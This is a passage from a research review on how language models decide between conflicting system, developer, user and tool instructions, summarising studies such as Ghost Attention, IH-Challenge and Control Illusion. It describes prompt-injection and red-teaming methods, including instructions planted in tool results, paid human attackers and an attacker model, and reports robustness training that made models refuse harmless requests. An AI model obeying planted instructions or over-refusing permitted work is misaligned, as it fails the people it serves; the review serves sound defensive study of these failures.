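Packing without balancing the tasks also lowered the second-turn score from 4.60 to 4.20 out of 10, while the first-turn score rose slightly. Balanced packing raised the second-turn score to 5.01. This small test isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the mix of examples in a sequence matters as well as the packing itself.

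The study began with the observation that the original model answered a question about the date correctly when its system prompt gave the date after the default sentence, but gave a wrong date when the date came first. The researchers suspect that the model had seen so few different system prompts in training that it looked for information only after the familiar words. This is a single example, but it suggests a way training data could favour a position even if no conversations are cut.

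In *Threshold Filtering Packing for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that masks made much less difference. Across three models and three tests, random packing with a mask scored within 1.1 points of random packing without one. Their method, which packs related but not near-identical examples together, beat the best alternative by 3.1 to 4.3 points in mathematics. They did not test system messages or conflicting instructions either.

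### How long a system message keeps its force

If fine-tuning gives models too little practice with distant instructions, they should follow system messages less reliably as conversations get longer. This does happen, although other causes could have the same effect.

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French" for one and an instruction to be joyful for the other. At each round they swapped in a test question and scored the answer with a short program. Over eight rounds, Llama-2-chat-70B followed its own system prompt less and less and gradually began to follow its partner's. Its input included the partner's messages but not the partner's prompt, so it was picking up the manner of the conversation.

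The drift doesn't show that anyone cut system messages from the training data. Training on conversations without them would encourage a model to copy the conversation, but a pretrained model already tends to continue text in the style it finds. Li and colleagues measured attention in one part of a smaller Llama 2 model and found that the share on the system prompt stayed roughly level within a reply and fell sharply between turns. If attention were spread evenly over all tokens, the share would decline smoothly regardless of turns, and a 300-token system message would receive 50% at token 600 and 6% at token 5,000. The researchers found the drop between turns alongside the drift and treat it as a possible cause.

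Newer models retain instructions for longer, but unevenly. In a 40-scenario pilot reported in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), retention between turns 20 and 50 fell from 100% to 95% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, from 92.5% to 82.5% for GPT-5.4 and from 47.5% to 32.5% for Gemini-3.1-Pro. The study links most of the failures to a gap between recall and compliance rather than to lost access to early text. In *SEQUOR* (2026), accuracy on a single standing constraint fell by at most 12% over 50 turns. The average drop was 27% when constraints were added or changed at arbitrary points.

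These are measures of persistence, not precedence, because a rule can fade without anything overriding it. *IHDec* (2026) describes a test in which the user's instructions conflict with the system message, which should take priority. Models did worse over several turns than in one, and worst when the user contradicted the system message twice. The study attributes this largely to the dialogue history, which reinforces the format the user asked for. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models told to play a character drifted toward how they behave with no character assigned, so a model's defaults can replace a fading instruction, as can the user's habits.

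Sometimes instructions are cut while the model is in use, and training can't make a model obey text it never receives. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes a system that saves space by passing only the relevant earlier turns to the model. When the researchers removed the component that retains standing instructions, the system's score for following instructions fell from 8.18 to 1.95.

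*DIAL* (2026) is one of two studies that come close to testing layout in this setting. It presents a method for steering how strongly a concept shapes a model's replies. The original version was trained on single exchanges, and its steering weakened over a ten-turn conversation, with the overall score at 0.75 by turn ten. When the researchers put earlier turns before half of the training requests, the score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout the conversation. This is good evidence that the text before a training example affects how well the steering persists, though the steering acted on the network's computation and was not an instruction in the prompt.

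*TurnWise* (2026) reports how shortening added training conversations affects a model's score on a test of multi-turn quality. The model scored 10.0 without the added conversations, 16.9 when each had at most one user turn, 20.7 with at most two, 21.3 with four and 20.7 with eight. Dropping everything after the second user turn therefore barely changed general quality. The test did not measure whether it made the model less likely to keep following an opening instruction.

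No published fine-tuning experiment appears to vary truncation or packing and then test whether the model follows a system message or a conflicting user request. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) tests truncation, but on a model's worked reasoning, where it compares keeping the beginning, the end or both. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) measures how well models follow system messages after fine-tuning, but it varies the training examples and training method, not truncation or packing.

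### Ghost Attention

Meta had tried to fix the drift about seven months before Li and colleagues published their measurements. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that early chat versions of the model forgot an opening instruction after a few turns, so Meta rearranged the training dialogues using a method called Ghost Attention.

The method starts with an existing dialogue and an instruction that should apply throughout, such as "Act as Napoleon". Meta attached the instruction to every user message, which made it easy to follow, and had the latest chat model write replies. It then deleted the instruction from every message except the first. Because the earlier replies might not match the instruction, Meta trained only on the last reply, setting the loss to zero on all earlier turns. In the finished example, the last reply follows an instruction that appears only in the first message.

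Ghost Attention does nearly the reverse of keeping only the end of the 5,000-token conversation. That truncation removes the distant instruction but leaves a run of replies that follow it, which the model can copy. Ghost Attention keeps the distant instruction and removes the nearby reminders, and copying earlier replies doesn't help when they don't follow the instruction.

Meta reports that the trained model stayed consistent for more than 20 turns, until it reached its context limit. The training instructions covered only hobbies, languages and public figures, yet the model also followed "Always answer with Haiku". Meta also tried the method on Llama 1, which was pretrained on 2,048-token sequences and then fine-tuned on sequences of up to 4,096. That model "arguably" still picked up the instructed attributes beyond 2,048 tokens. If so, fine-tuning taught the model to follow opening instructions,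 at least to some extent, at distances longer than any in pretraining, and the pretraining layout doesn't set a hard limit on how far an instruction's effect can extend.

The drift that Li and colleagues found in Llama-2-chat-70B suggests that Meta's training only partly solved the problem. Their prompts included answer formats and facts to remember, which Meta's training instructions did not cover, and their simulated user had a strong manner of its own. *StateWise* (2026) reports a similar limit for newer training on rules that change during a conversation. Without that training, the share of rules a model kept fell from 0.887 to 0.653 over eight turns. Training raised the share by 4 to 9 points throughout the conversation, which is less than the 23-point drop.

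Ghost Attention is hard to place among the competing explanations. It leaves the architecture alone, and its examples don't rank the system above the user, since the user never objects to the persona the model is told to adopt, such as Napoleon. It changes the layout of the training data by altering where an instruction sits in relation to the reply that obeys it. But Meta chose that layout to get a particular behaviour, and the new replies were as much a part of the method as the deletions. Ghost Attention therefore supports the claim that layout can affect how long a model follows an instruction. It gives much less support to the claim that accidents of packing and truncation decide which instructions a model obeys, because developers who notice such an effect can train against it.

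## The case that precedence comes from deliberate training

Ghost Attention made models follow an opening instruction for longer, but the users in its examples never asked for anything that the instruction ruled out. Supporters of deliberate training argue that models learn to rank instructions by training on examples where users do make such requests. On this view, a model without that training treats all the instructions in its input much alike, whoever sent them, and training on conflicts teaches it the order that developers want. The fine-tuning loss fits this view, since it doesn't directly train a model to resolve conflicts that its examples never contain.

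In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. Operating systems prevent this by giving programs different privileges. They proposed doing the same for messages, with system messages ranked first, then user messages, then tool results.

### Aligned and conflicting examples

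A model that ignored every lower-ranked instruction would be safe but useless. For example, a company's car-sales chatbot should switch to Spanish if a customer asks. Wallace and colleagues therefore built two kinds of training example.

For compatible instructions, they split a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and put the parts into messages of different rank. They then trained the model to give the reply it would have given if the system message had contained the whole request. These examples teach the model to follow a user's instruction when it is compatible with the system's.

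For instructions that conflict, the training target was the reply the model would have given without the lower-ranked instruction. In one example, the system message is a request for the main verbs in a text, and the text is an instruction to become a greeting bot. The correct reply lists the verbs in that instruction. To produce these replies, the team temporarily told the model to treat any instructions in the text as data. It discarded replies that followed those instructions anyway, then deleted the temporary instruction before training. Meta had used much the same technique in Ghost Attention. When the model could not sensibly continue, the target was a refusal.

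The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data and compared it with a version fine-tuned the same way but without the hierarchy examples. Training improved robustness by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack deliberately left out of the training data. Just describing the ranking in the system message improved robustness far less. The trained model also refused more harmless requests on two tests where the requests were designed to look like attacks.

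Both versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model now long out of date, had the same pretraining, so the way OpenAI cut and packed its pretraining text can't explain why they differ. Fine-tuning can evidently change which instruction a model follows. But the experiment doesn't show what determined the original model's order of precedence, and cut documents could still have contributed to it.

### The roles in gpt-oss

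OpenAI later added a developer role between system and user, so that a company hosting a model can set rules that another company building a product on it can't override. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the intended ranking of roles for two models whose weights anyone can download. In their chat template, called harmony, the order is system, developer, user, assistant, tool.

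OpenAI collected examples in which these roles conflicted and trained the models to follow the system message over the developer's and the developer's over the user's. The ranking came from these examples, since the template only named the roles. In ordinary conversations, though, the higher-ranked message usually comes first, so a model that obeys it could be going by either role or position.

Both models generally did worse than OpenAI's earlier o4-mini on tests of the hierarchy, although they were about as good at resisting known tricks for getting forbidden content. OpenAI did not know why. The mismatch suggests that refusing harmful requests and following the hierarchy are partly separate skills.

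Other researchers have refined the ranking. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks and trains on pairs of better and worse replies. Its loss function requires a wider margin between them when the conflicting instructions are further apart in rank. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) extends the training to conflicts where some of the instructions are in an image.

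### Conflicts that a short program can check

The most detailed account of such training at a leading lab comes from Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also at OpenAI. They define the correct behaviour by narrowing down a set of acceptable replies. Let $A_0$ contain every possible reply, and let $R_k$ contain the replies that satisfy the instructions of the $k$-th role, counting from the top. The acceptable replies after $k$ roles are then

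$$A_k = \begin{cases} A_{k-1} & \text{if no reply is in both } A_{k-1} \text{ and } R_k \\ A_{k-1} \cap R_k & \text{if at least one is} \end{cases}$$

If the system message asks for JSON, only JSON replies are acceptable. If the user then asks for plain prose, no reply can satisfy both requests, so the user's request has no effect. If the user asks for Spanish instead, a reply can satisfy both, and the acceptable replies are JSON with Spanish text.

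If a higher-ranked instruction requires JSON and a user asks for Spanish prose, the formula, taken literally, discards the user's whole request, because no reply can be both. But the paper's explanation discards only the conflicting part, which leaves Spanish JSON. OpenAI's design also includes recency, but only as a tiebreaker. In a prompt for a checking model, the team specified that the later of two instructions wins when they have equal authority.

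The team trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies, a grader scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), a summary of the work, lists three ways this can go wrong:

- The model may fail because the task is too hard, which says nothing about whether it respects the ranking.
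- If another language model does the grading, it may misjudge a subtle conflict.
- The model may find a shortcut, such as refusing anything that looks suspicious.

Guo and colleagues kept the tasks simple and graded them with short Python programs to avoid the first two problems. Each task has a higher-ranked instruction, a program that checks whether the reply obeys it, and an empty slot for a lower-ranked message. The instruction might be to include the word "kiwi" or to produce valid JSON. Some tasks combine two to six such rules, and others ask the model to find the latest city name in a message and print it in a fixed form. Since the program checks only the higher-ranked instruction, it works with any lower-ranked message.

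During training, a second model without safety guardrails writes the message for the slot. It tests a message on the current version of the model being trained, receives the result of the check on the reply, and revises the message within a limited number of attempts. The conflicts therefore get harder as the model being trained improves.

A separate group of tasks guards against refusals by including harmless requests that look forbidden. In one, the higher-ranked message includes a password described as not confidential, and the model fails if it refuses to reveal it.

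### What the training changed

The team trained GPT-5-Mini on these tasks, mixed with a few that were meant to preserve its general abilities. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The individual scores are less even:

| Test | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| System against user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Developer against user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System against developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
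| Instructions planted in tool results (OpenAI's own test) | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Harmless requests, similar to the training tasks | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Harmless requests, from another dataset | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Share of replies preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Score for user preferences | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The first three tests use conversations that people wrote to break earlier OpenAI models. These conversations come from a different source than the training tasks, so the gains on two of the tests show that training on "kiwi" and JSON carries over to less artificial conflicts. The score on the third test, which sets system instructions against developer instructions, did not improve at all. If the model had learned one general ranking, that score should have risen too, unless faults in the test kept it down.

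The training slightly worsened results in the last two rows, as the paper acknowledges, although OpenAI's summary lists them under a heading of no capability loss. Scores on hard science and mathematics questions did not fall.

Without the tasks that penalise refusals, the robustness score would have been even higher, at 95.7%. But the score for answering harmless requests would have dropped from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on a set of safety-sensitive conversations from 77.3% to 61.3%. A model can therefore score higher on robustness by refusing too much.

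Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models, with a bounty for success. The attackers broke 36.2% of tasks with the original model and 11.7% with the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model (about 52, versus 33). When the team trained another model to attack the trained one, the attacking model's success rate rose steadily. The training makes violations rarer, but a persistent attacker can still cause them.

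One of the team's additional defences repeats the higher-ranked instruction after the lower-ranked one. It made GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. For the trained model, such defences generally added little robustness and reduced ability more. This would fit with training having made the model less dependent on a reminder close to its reply. But the repetition could also have helped the original model regardless of where it was placed.

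GPT-5-Mini also can't stand in for an untrained model. It already resolved more than 80% of the conflicts between roles correctly at the start of the experiment, and OpenAI says it trains its models to follow the hierarchy. The experiment therefore measures what better training adds, and gives little evidence about what a model does without such training.

### When the ranking is written in the prompt

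In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) train models to reason about which instructions take precedence. The models write out their reasoning before they reply, and the training rewards replies that obey the system message. The dataset has 7,192 pairs of system and user messages. In half of them, Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the user's message to conflict with the system message while keeping the user's main request.

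In one original pair, the system message includes an instruction to highlight at least eight sections, and the user asks for a five-step plan for a cheap, healthy meal. In the rewritten pair, the user also asks for no special formatting. A program that counts highlighted sections can grade both replies, so the team didn't need a new check for each conflict.

During both training and testing, the team added a hint to the system message instructing the model to think about how the two messages relate and to follow the system prompt if they conflict. The scores below are from the conflicting part of IHEval, a benchmark for the instruction hierarchy. All the models reason before replying.

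| Model | No hint, no training | Hint only | Hint and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32.1% | 34.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.8% | 46.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 47.8% | 66.0% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 20.2% | 20.0% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.1% | 91.0% | 92.5% |

For the first four models, training added 17 to 23 points to the better of the two untrained scores. Training Qwen3-8B with random rewards gave a score of 41.1%, lower than with the hint alone, so the content of the reward mattered. Training it on the same number of examples but with no conflicts gave 54.0%. Ordinary practice at obeying system messages therefore accounts for about 7.5 points of its 17-point gain, and the conflicting examples for the other 9.5. This is good evidence that conflicts teach something extra, but it also shows that a model can improve at handling conflicts without training on any.

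Although the training used only single exchanges, it raised Qwen3-8B's score on IHEval's multi-turn conflicts from 40.6% with the hint to 84.5%. Models may therefore not need long training conversations to keep following a system message over several turns.

The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with the claim that training on conflicts installs the ranking. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, stating the ranking in the prompt added 20 points and the training added 1.5. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues had found that stating the ranking did far less than training. A capable reasoning model can apparently apply a ranking stated in its prompt, at least when the conflict is plain. Qwen's earlier training may already have included conflicts, so it isn't a clean example of a model without such training.

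### Twelve ranks in one message

If training gave models a general ability to rank instructions, they should be able to follow rankings they have not seen before. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, tested this on 853 tasks with up to 12 ranks. They tagged instructions with numbers and told the model that lower numbers take precedence. For example, if an instruction with rank 7 asks for code indented with tabs and one with rank 3 asks for four spaces, the model should use spaces. The researchers assigned the ranks at random, so an instruction's position does not indicate its rank.

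Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 42.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported more than 99% for GPT-5 on some tests with two ranks. One wrong choice fails the whole task, so a model can score low even if most of its choices are correct. The coding tasks have six winning style instructions on average, and a model that got each of them right 90% of the time, independently, would pass only $0.9^6 \approx 53\%$ of such tasks.

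Adding ranks and conflicts lowered accuracy even when the number of winning instructions stayed the same. Accuracy on coding tasks was 6.8 to 24.1 points lower, depending on the model, with 12 ranks and up to 11 conflicts than with six ranks and no conflicts.

The researchers also tried a second format, with different tags and a rule that the higher number wins. The winning instructions did not change, but accuracy on the coding tasks fell by 8.4 points for GPT-5.4 and 8.0 for Claude Opus 4.6. Other models gained, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall score rose to 46.8%. Changing the numbers slightly while keeping their order switched 16.4% of GPT-5.4's coding results between pass and fail, though some of those switches could be ordinary variation between runs.

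These results weaken the case for training less than the headline scores suggest. All the conflicting instructions are in the same message, so they have the same role, and the tags are ordinary text. The benchmark tests whether a model can apply a ranking given in the prompt, which GPT-5.4 may never have been trained to do with 12 ranks. The results do show that skill with a few fixed roles doesn't automatically generalize. Reasoning also affects performance, as GPT-5.4 passed 15.5% of the coding tasks with reasoning turned off and 60.9% at the highest setting tested.

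### Failures that remain between roles

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) separates three things a model must do before a ranking of instructions can help it: notice the relevant instructions, decide which one takes precedence, and write a reply that follows that decision. Noticing can be hard because the same text may be information or an instruction, depending on the user's task. An email that asks for a product's release date is information if the user wants a summary of the inbox, but it is a request to act on if the user wants the model to answer the emails.

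They took conflicts between system and user instructions from IHEval and inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the two instructions. When a model obeyed the wrong instruction, they searched its written reasoning for the first step that failed. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of what the network computed, but the errors differed in informative ways.

Failures generally increased with the distance between instructions. On rules about format and wording, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly gave priority to the wrong instruction when the instructions were close together. When they were further apart, its reasoning more often left out the system's rule. On safety tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often reached the right decision but then wrote a reply that contradicted it.

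In a smaller experiment, a system message told Gemma-4-31B-IT to respond only in English, and the user later asked for the previous reply in French. The model replied in English 61.7% of the time with one exchange inserted before the request, and never with eight. When the researchers asked it directly whether the request conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, it answered correctly almost every time, for every number of inserted exchanges tested.

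Failures grew with distance, as the layout case would predict, but nothing in the experiment ties that growth to how the training text was cut. The direct question also rules out the simplest version of the layout explanation, in which the model can no longer retrieve the early instruction. When asked directly, Gemma could find the rule and recognise the conflict, though it didn't do so unprompted.

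*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) provides the widest comparison between models. They ran 2,323 conflicts on 32 model configurations, five times each. On average, models followed the system's rule over the user's request in 84.6% of cases, and the user's task over instructions in tool results in 69.6%. Without a conflict, they succeeded more than 96% of the time, so most failures came from the conflict rather than the difficulty of the task.

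GPT-5.4 scored 98.3% on system-user conflicts and 97.2% on user-tool conflicts, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% and 100%. Both did far better than they had with 12 written ranks, as one would expect if their developers had trained them on these particular roles. But a chat template with roles evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will rank them. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% on system-user conflicts but only 61.2% on user-tool conflicts, and Qwen 3 235B-A22B scored 60.4% and 5.4%.

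The models also resisted some planted instructions much better than others. They resisted 80.3% of the time when a tool result told them to leak information, but only 49.8% of the time when it told them to change the format of the reply, such as its language. If models ranked instructions by role, they would treat both the same, since both come from a tool. The gap makes more sense if training has taught models to recognise harmful requests, which raises the question of whether they learn roles at all.

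The wording of the higher-ranked instruction also strongly affected obedience. McCauley and colleagues compared plain system rules with versions that added stricter clauses, including an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule. With the stricter clauses, average obedience rose from 78.3% to 93.2%, and obedience for Qwen 3 235B-A22B rose from 33.1% to 70.6%. The conflicting messages had the same roles in the same order in both versions, so the added words caused the increase.

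## The case that models read authority from wording

Stricter wording can make a model obey a system rule more often, even when the rule's role and place in the prompt stay the same. One explanation is that models learn in pretraining which wording people obey. Ordinary text is full of employees who do what the boss asks, patients who take a doctor's advice and people who go along with the majority. To predict such text well, a model has to learn whose wishes usually prevail. It learns the system and user roles mainly in chat training, from far less text. On this view, an instruction gains force when it seems to come from a superior, an expert or a majority, whatever its role. The way engineers cut and pack the text would matter much less than what the text describes.

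### Six models and a blog post about Japan

Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, combined 100 writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, with six pairs of incompatible requirements. The pairs concerned language (English or French), case (capitals or lowercase), the number of words, the number of sentences, whether to include certain keywords, and how often to use the word "like". Each prompt put one requirement in the system message and the conflicting one in the user's message with the task. Testing each pair both ways round gave 1,200 prompts, and a program could check which requirement each reply met.

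Let $R_1$ be the share of replies that meet only the system's requirement and $R_2$ the share that meet only the user's. The team's priority adherence ratio is

$$\text{PAR} = \frac{R_1}{R_1 + R_2}$$

which is the system's win rate over decided replies. To measure preferences that have nothing to do with roles, the team also put both requirements in the user's message, in both orders, and computed a constraint bias:

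$$\text{CB} = \frac{R_{c1} - R_{c2}}{R_{c1} + R_{c2}}$$

Here $R_{c1}$ and $R_{c2}$ are the shares of replies that meet each requirement. A model that writes 80 replies in English and 20 in French has a bias of 0.6 towards English.

The six models are all from 2024. They met a single requirement 75% to 91% of the time when nothing conflicted with it. When there was a conflict, they met only the system message's requirement in 9.6% (Qwen2.5-7B) to 45.8% (GPT-4o mini) of replies, averaged over several prompt formats. Adding a statement to the system message that the model must always follow the requirement raised GPT-4o's score on short prompts from 47.0% to 63.8%, but Qwen's only from 10.1% to 11.8%. In McCauley and colleagues' benchmark, some newer models do far better.

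All six models preferred lowercase to capitals, more sentences to fewer, and leaving the keywords out to including them. What an instruction asks for can therefore help decide whether a model obeys it over a conflicting one, whoever sends it. Geng and colleagues think the preference for lowercase probably reflects how common lowercase is in training text. Other preferences differed between models. Qwen strongly favoured replies under 50 words, while Llama-3.1-8B favoured replies over 300.

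### The CEO and the intern

For three of the models, the team then put both requirements in the user's message and attributed them to different people or publications. The 2025 version of *Control Illusion* gives the wording. In one format, a CEO "requires" one thing and an intern "requires" the opposite. In another, a paper in *Nature* recommends one thing and a personal blog suggests the reverse. The last format contrasts what over 90% of surveyed professionals do with a single participant's proposal. The table gives the priority adherence ratio for each format, as a percentage.

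| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4 | 54.0 | 57.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5 | 70.0 | 73.2 | 77.8 |

For each model, every figure for a social hierarchy is higher than the system-user figure. Geng and colleagues conclude that models learn social hierarchies in pretraining, and that these hierarchies influence behaviour more than the system and user roles do.

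The results support a weaker claim. The team varied both the order of the requirements and which of them the CEO backed, so a model that ignored the titles would score 50%. The CEO's title moved Qwen only 4 points from that baseline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the intern about twice as often as the CEO, and it followed the blog more often than *Nature*. Only GPT-4o mini showed a large effect in the expected direction for all three framings.

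The system-user column can't be read the same way, because the system message always came first and the task was always in the user's message. Qwen's 14.4% means that it followed the user's requirement in about 86% of decided replies, perhaps because of the user role, the later position or the nearby task. The figure doesn't show that Qwen was indifferent to the source. The experiment also never set a CEO's demand in a user message against a system message, so it doesn't show that the CEO would win.

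### Inside one model

In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a difference between the two kinds of conflict. The prompts were the 1,200 from *Control Illusion* and 120,000 new ones, covering five kinds of requirement and the same four contests (system and user, CEO and intern, *Nature* and blog, majority and minority). For each prompt, Zeng recorded the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the last token before the reply. Zeng then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on these activations to predict whether the reply would follow the higher-ranked instruction, the lower-ranked one or neither.

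The probes scored above 0.89 in every setting, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the information was present by about the tenth of the network's 32 layers. The probes for the three social contests used similar activation patterns, but the system-user probe used an almost unrelated one. This fits the idea that models learn social rank and chat roles separately. But the social prompts put both instructions in one message, so the probes may partly reflect where the instructions were.

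Zeng also estimated how much each instruction contributed, through attention, to the first token of the reply. The system's instruction contributed at least as much as the user's in 6.5% of prompts, and the majority's at least as much as the minority's in 71.0%. The two instructions pushed in opposite directions in 25.6% of system-user prompts and 16.4% of majority-minority prompts. Zeng infers that the model detects system-user conflicts but has no stable rule for resolving them in the system's favour. Some of the majority's advantage may be an artefact, because Zeng counted the phrase introducing each instruction as part of it, and the majority's phrase is more than twice as long as the minority's.

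If a majority's instruction influences a model more than a system message does, perhaps that influence can be transferred to system-user conflicts. Zeng subtracted the average activations for system-user prompts from those for majority-minority prompts, then added the difference to the model's activations during new system-user conflicts, a technique called steering. In one test, the system message limited a reply about China's capital to fewer than five words, while the user asked for at least 30. Stronger steering shortened the reply, as the system message required, but it also did so when the requests were swapped and the user wanted the shorter reply. In another test, steering made the model repeat the word "like" more often, whether the request for repetition came from the system message or the user.

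Zeng concludes that steering made the model follow instructions more in general but did not restore the system's priority. The second claim is better supported than the first. The evidence comes from a few examples, and adding a random vector also shortened some replies. At high steering strengths the text broke down, and one reply contained "like" 339 times.

A later method did restore the system's priority. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) identify the attention heads (units that each compute attention separately) where the user's instruction contributes more to the first token than the system's. They then amplify the system instruction's contribution to those heads and reduce the user's. On short *Control Illusion* prompts, this raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B obeyed the system from 6.8% to 83.5% without retraining. The model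 evidently already had access to the system's instruction but gave it too little weight.

Reversing the method to favour the intern cut the same model's obedience to the CEO from 42.1% to 14.9%. The researchers have to specify which instruction to favour, so their success doesn't show where the original preference came from. They also found that, without steering, Llama-3.1-8B followed the majority in 44.3% of replies to short prompts and 60.4% of replies to longer ones, well below the "nearly guaranteed" obedience described in the workshop abstract of *Who is In Charge?*.

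### Deference or a stated priority?

A CEO outranks an intern by definition, so a prompt that contrasts the two nearly states which instruction matters more. A model could act on that without any habit of deferring to CEOs. The other framings in *Control Illusion* also differ in their verbs, since *Nature* "recommends" while the blog only "suggests". The CEO and the intern both "require", so theirs is the cleanest comparison, and it produced the lowest score of the three framings in every model.

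Stating a priority can work without any social content. The 2025 version of *Control Illusion* numbered the two requirements and added a sentence about which one to follow in a conflict. Numbering made that guidance more effective in all six models, and putting the guidance in the system message or the user message made little difference.

Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, found a similar contrast in a different task. Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano rated the same film review, were shown each other's status and rating, and could then change their own rating. When the prompt called one copy a senior expert and team leader and the other a junior trainee, the junior moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials and the senior in 24%. When the copies differed only in credentials, the gap was just 6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. If deference came mainly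 from associations in ordinary text, impressive credentials should have had more effect.

A larger experiment suggests that a stated rank isn't the whole explanation. In *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) gave five open models pairs of incompatible requests in a single user message, with a short phrase before the second request. They tried 400 phrases of 13 types, with nonsense text as a control. The table shows how often the models followed only the second request, averaged over the five models.

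| Text before the second request | Only the second request followed |
|---|---|
| None | 3.8% |
| Nonsense | 26.3% |
| Appeal to what others do | 26.1% |
| Endorsement by an authority | 44.9% |
| Command to give it priority | 56.9% |
| Claim of high status | 62.1% |
| Appeal to return a favour | 63.2% |

With no added text, the models usually tried to satisfy both requests. Nonsense alone caused much of the change, probably because it drew attention to the request after it. Priority commands and claims of status added much more, as one would expect if models act on stated priorities. But appeals to return a favour worked just as well. In one, the user mentions having been patient and asks for help in return, without claiming any rank. This is better evidence than the CEO's title that models learn social habits from text, although such a phrase may also suggest that the second request is the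 one the user now cares about.

Appeals to what others do had no more effect than nonsense, even though the majority was the strongest framing in *Control Illusion*. The phrases are not equivalent, however. One of the newer ones is that most AI assistants could do the task, which is no reason to prefer it to the other request. The order of the 13 types was very similar across the five models. Training on similar web text might explain this, but so could similar chat training.

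In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) tested eight models without giving them competing sources to rank. They asked trivia questions and added a note that endorsed a wrong answer. When the note cited a "verified source", every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro abandoned 45% to 88% of the answers it had previously got right. In the five open models, they also varied the note's wording while keeping the wrong answer the same. A hedged suggestion had the least effect in each model and a verified source the most, so the wording caused the difference.

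These were factual claims, and it is often sensible to believe a verified source. Kumar and Chopra treat which instructions to follow and which claims to believe as separate questions. A model could accept a false closing time from a web page and still refuse an order on the same page. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models also infer a message's sender partly from its style.

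### Changing the text itself

All these experiments used finished models, so none shows that pretraining text causes the effect. Chat training is another plausible cause. GPT-4o mini had the largest social effects in *Control Illusion*, and Geng and colleagues say OpenAI's models were explicitly trained on the instruction hierarchy. Training to rank system messages above user messages may have taught the model to look for a ranking in any prompt, including one that mentions a CEO and an intern.

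*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* traced cognitive biases mainly to pretraining by fine-tuning two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. A similar swap could test whether deference to a CEO comes from the pretrained model or the chat data. It wouldn't isolate the effect of the pretraining text, because OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture. Pretraining the same model on different text would be a more direct test, but the researchers considered it too expensive.

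Such an experiment could remove passages in which people defer to superiors, experts or majorities, while keeping the amount of text, the packing and the later chat training the same. If the CEO's advantage over the intern then shrank towards 50%, the content of pretraining text would have contributed to it. If the advantage stayed the same, chat training or the plain meaning of the prompt would be a better explanation. One weakness is that a model trained on few examples of people obeying CEOs might not learn that a CEO outranks an intern, and would then miss the stated priority as well.

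Adding text about invented titles to the training data would avoid this problem. Every version of the text would explain that a "tarn" outranks a "velk", but the stories would differ. In one version, people do what tarns ask. In another, they routinely ignore tarns and do what velks ask. If the model trained on the second version obeys velks while still answering correctly that tarns rank higher, it has learned deference from the behaviour in the stories. If both models obey tarns, they are applying the stated rank. Researchers could try this with little compute by continuing the pretraining of an open model on each version. Testing both models before and after the same chat training would show how much of the effect survives.

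## Is the special status of early text made by the data or by the architecture?

The system message usually comes first, so if the transformer itself favours early text, a company's instructions there have an advantage that nobody trained into the model. Rewriting the training text might change which words the model treats as authoritative, but it wouldn't change that order. Truncation should have the opposite effect and favour recent text, because cut documents give a model less practice with distant text. Both effects could exist at once, so it is useful to compare experiments that vary the data and the architecture separately.

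### What causal attention does before any training

Under causal attention, every later token can attend to the first one. The first token's advantage grows with each layer, because each layer applies attention to the previous layer's output.

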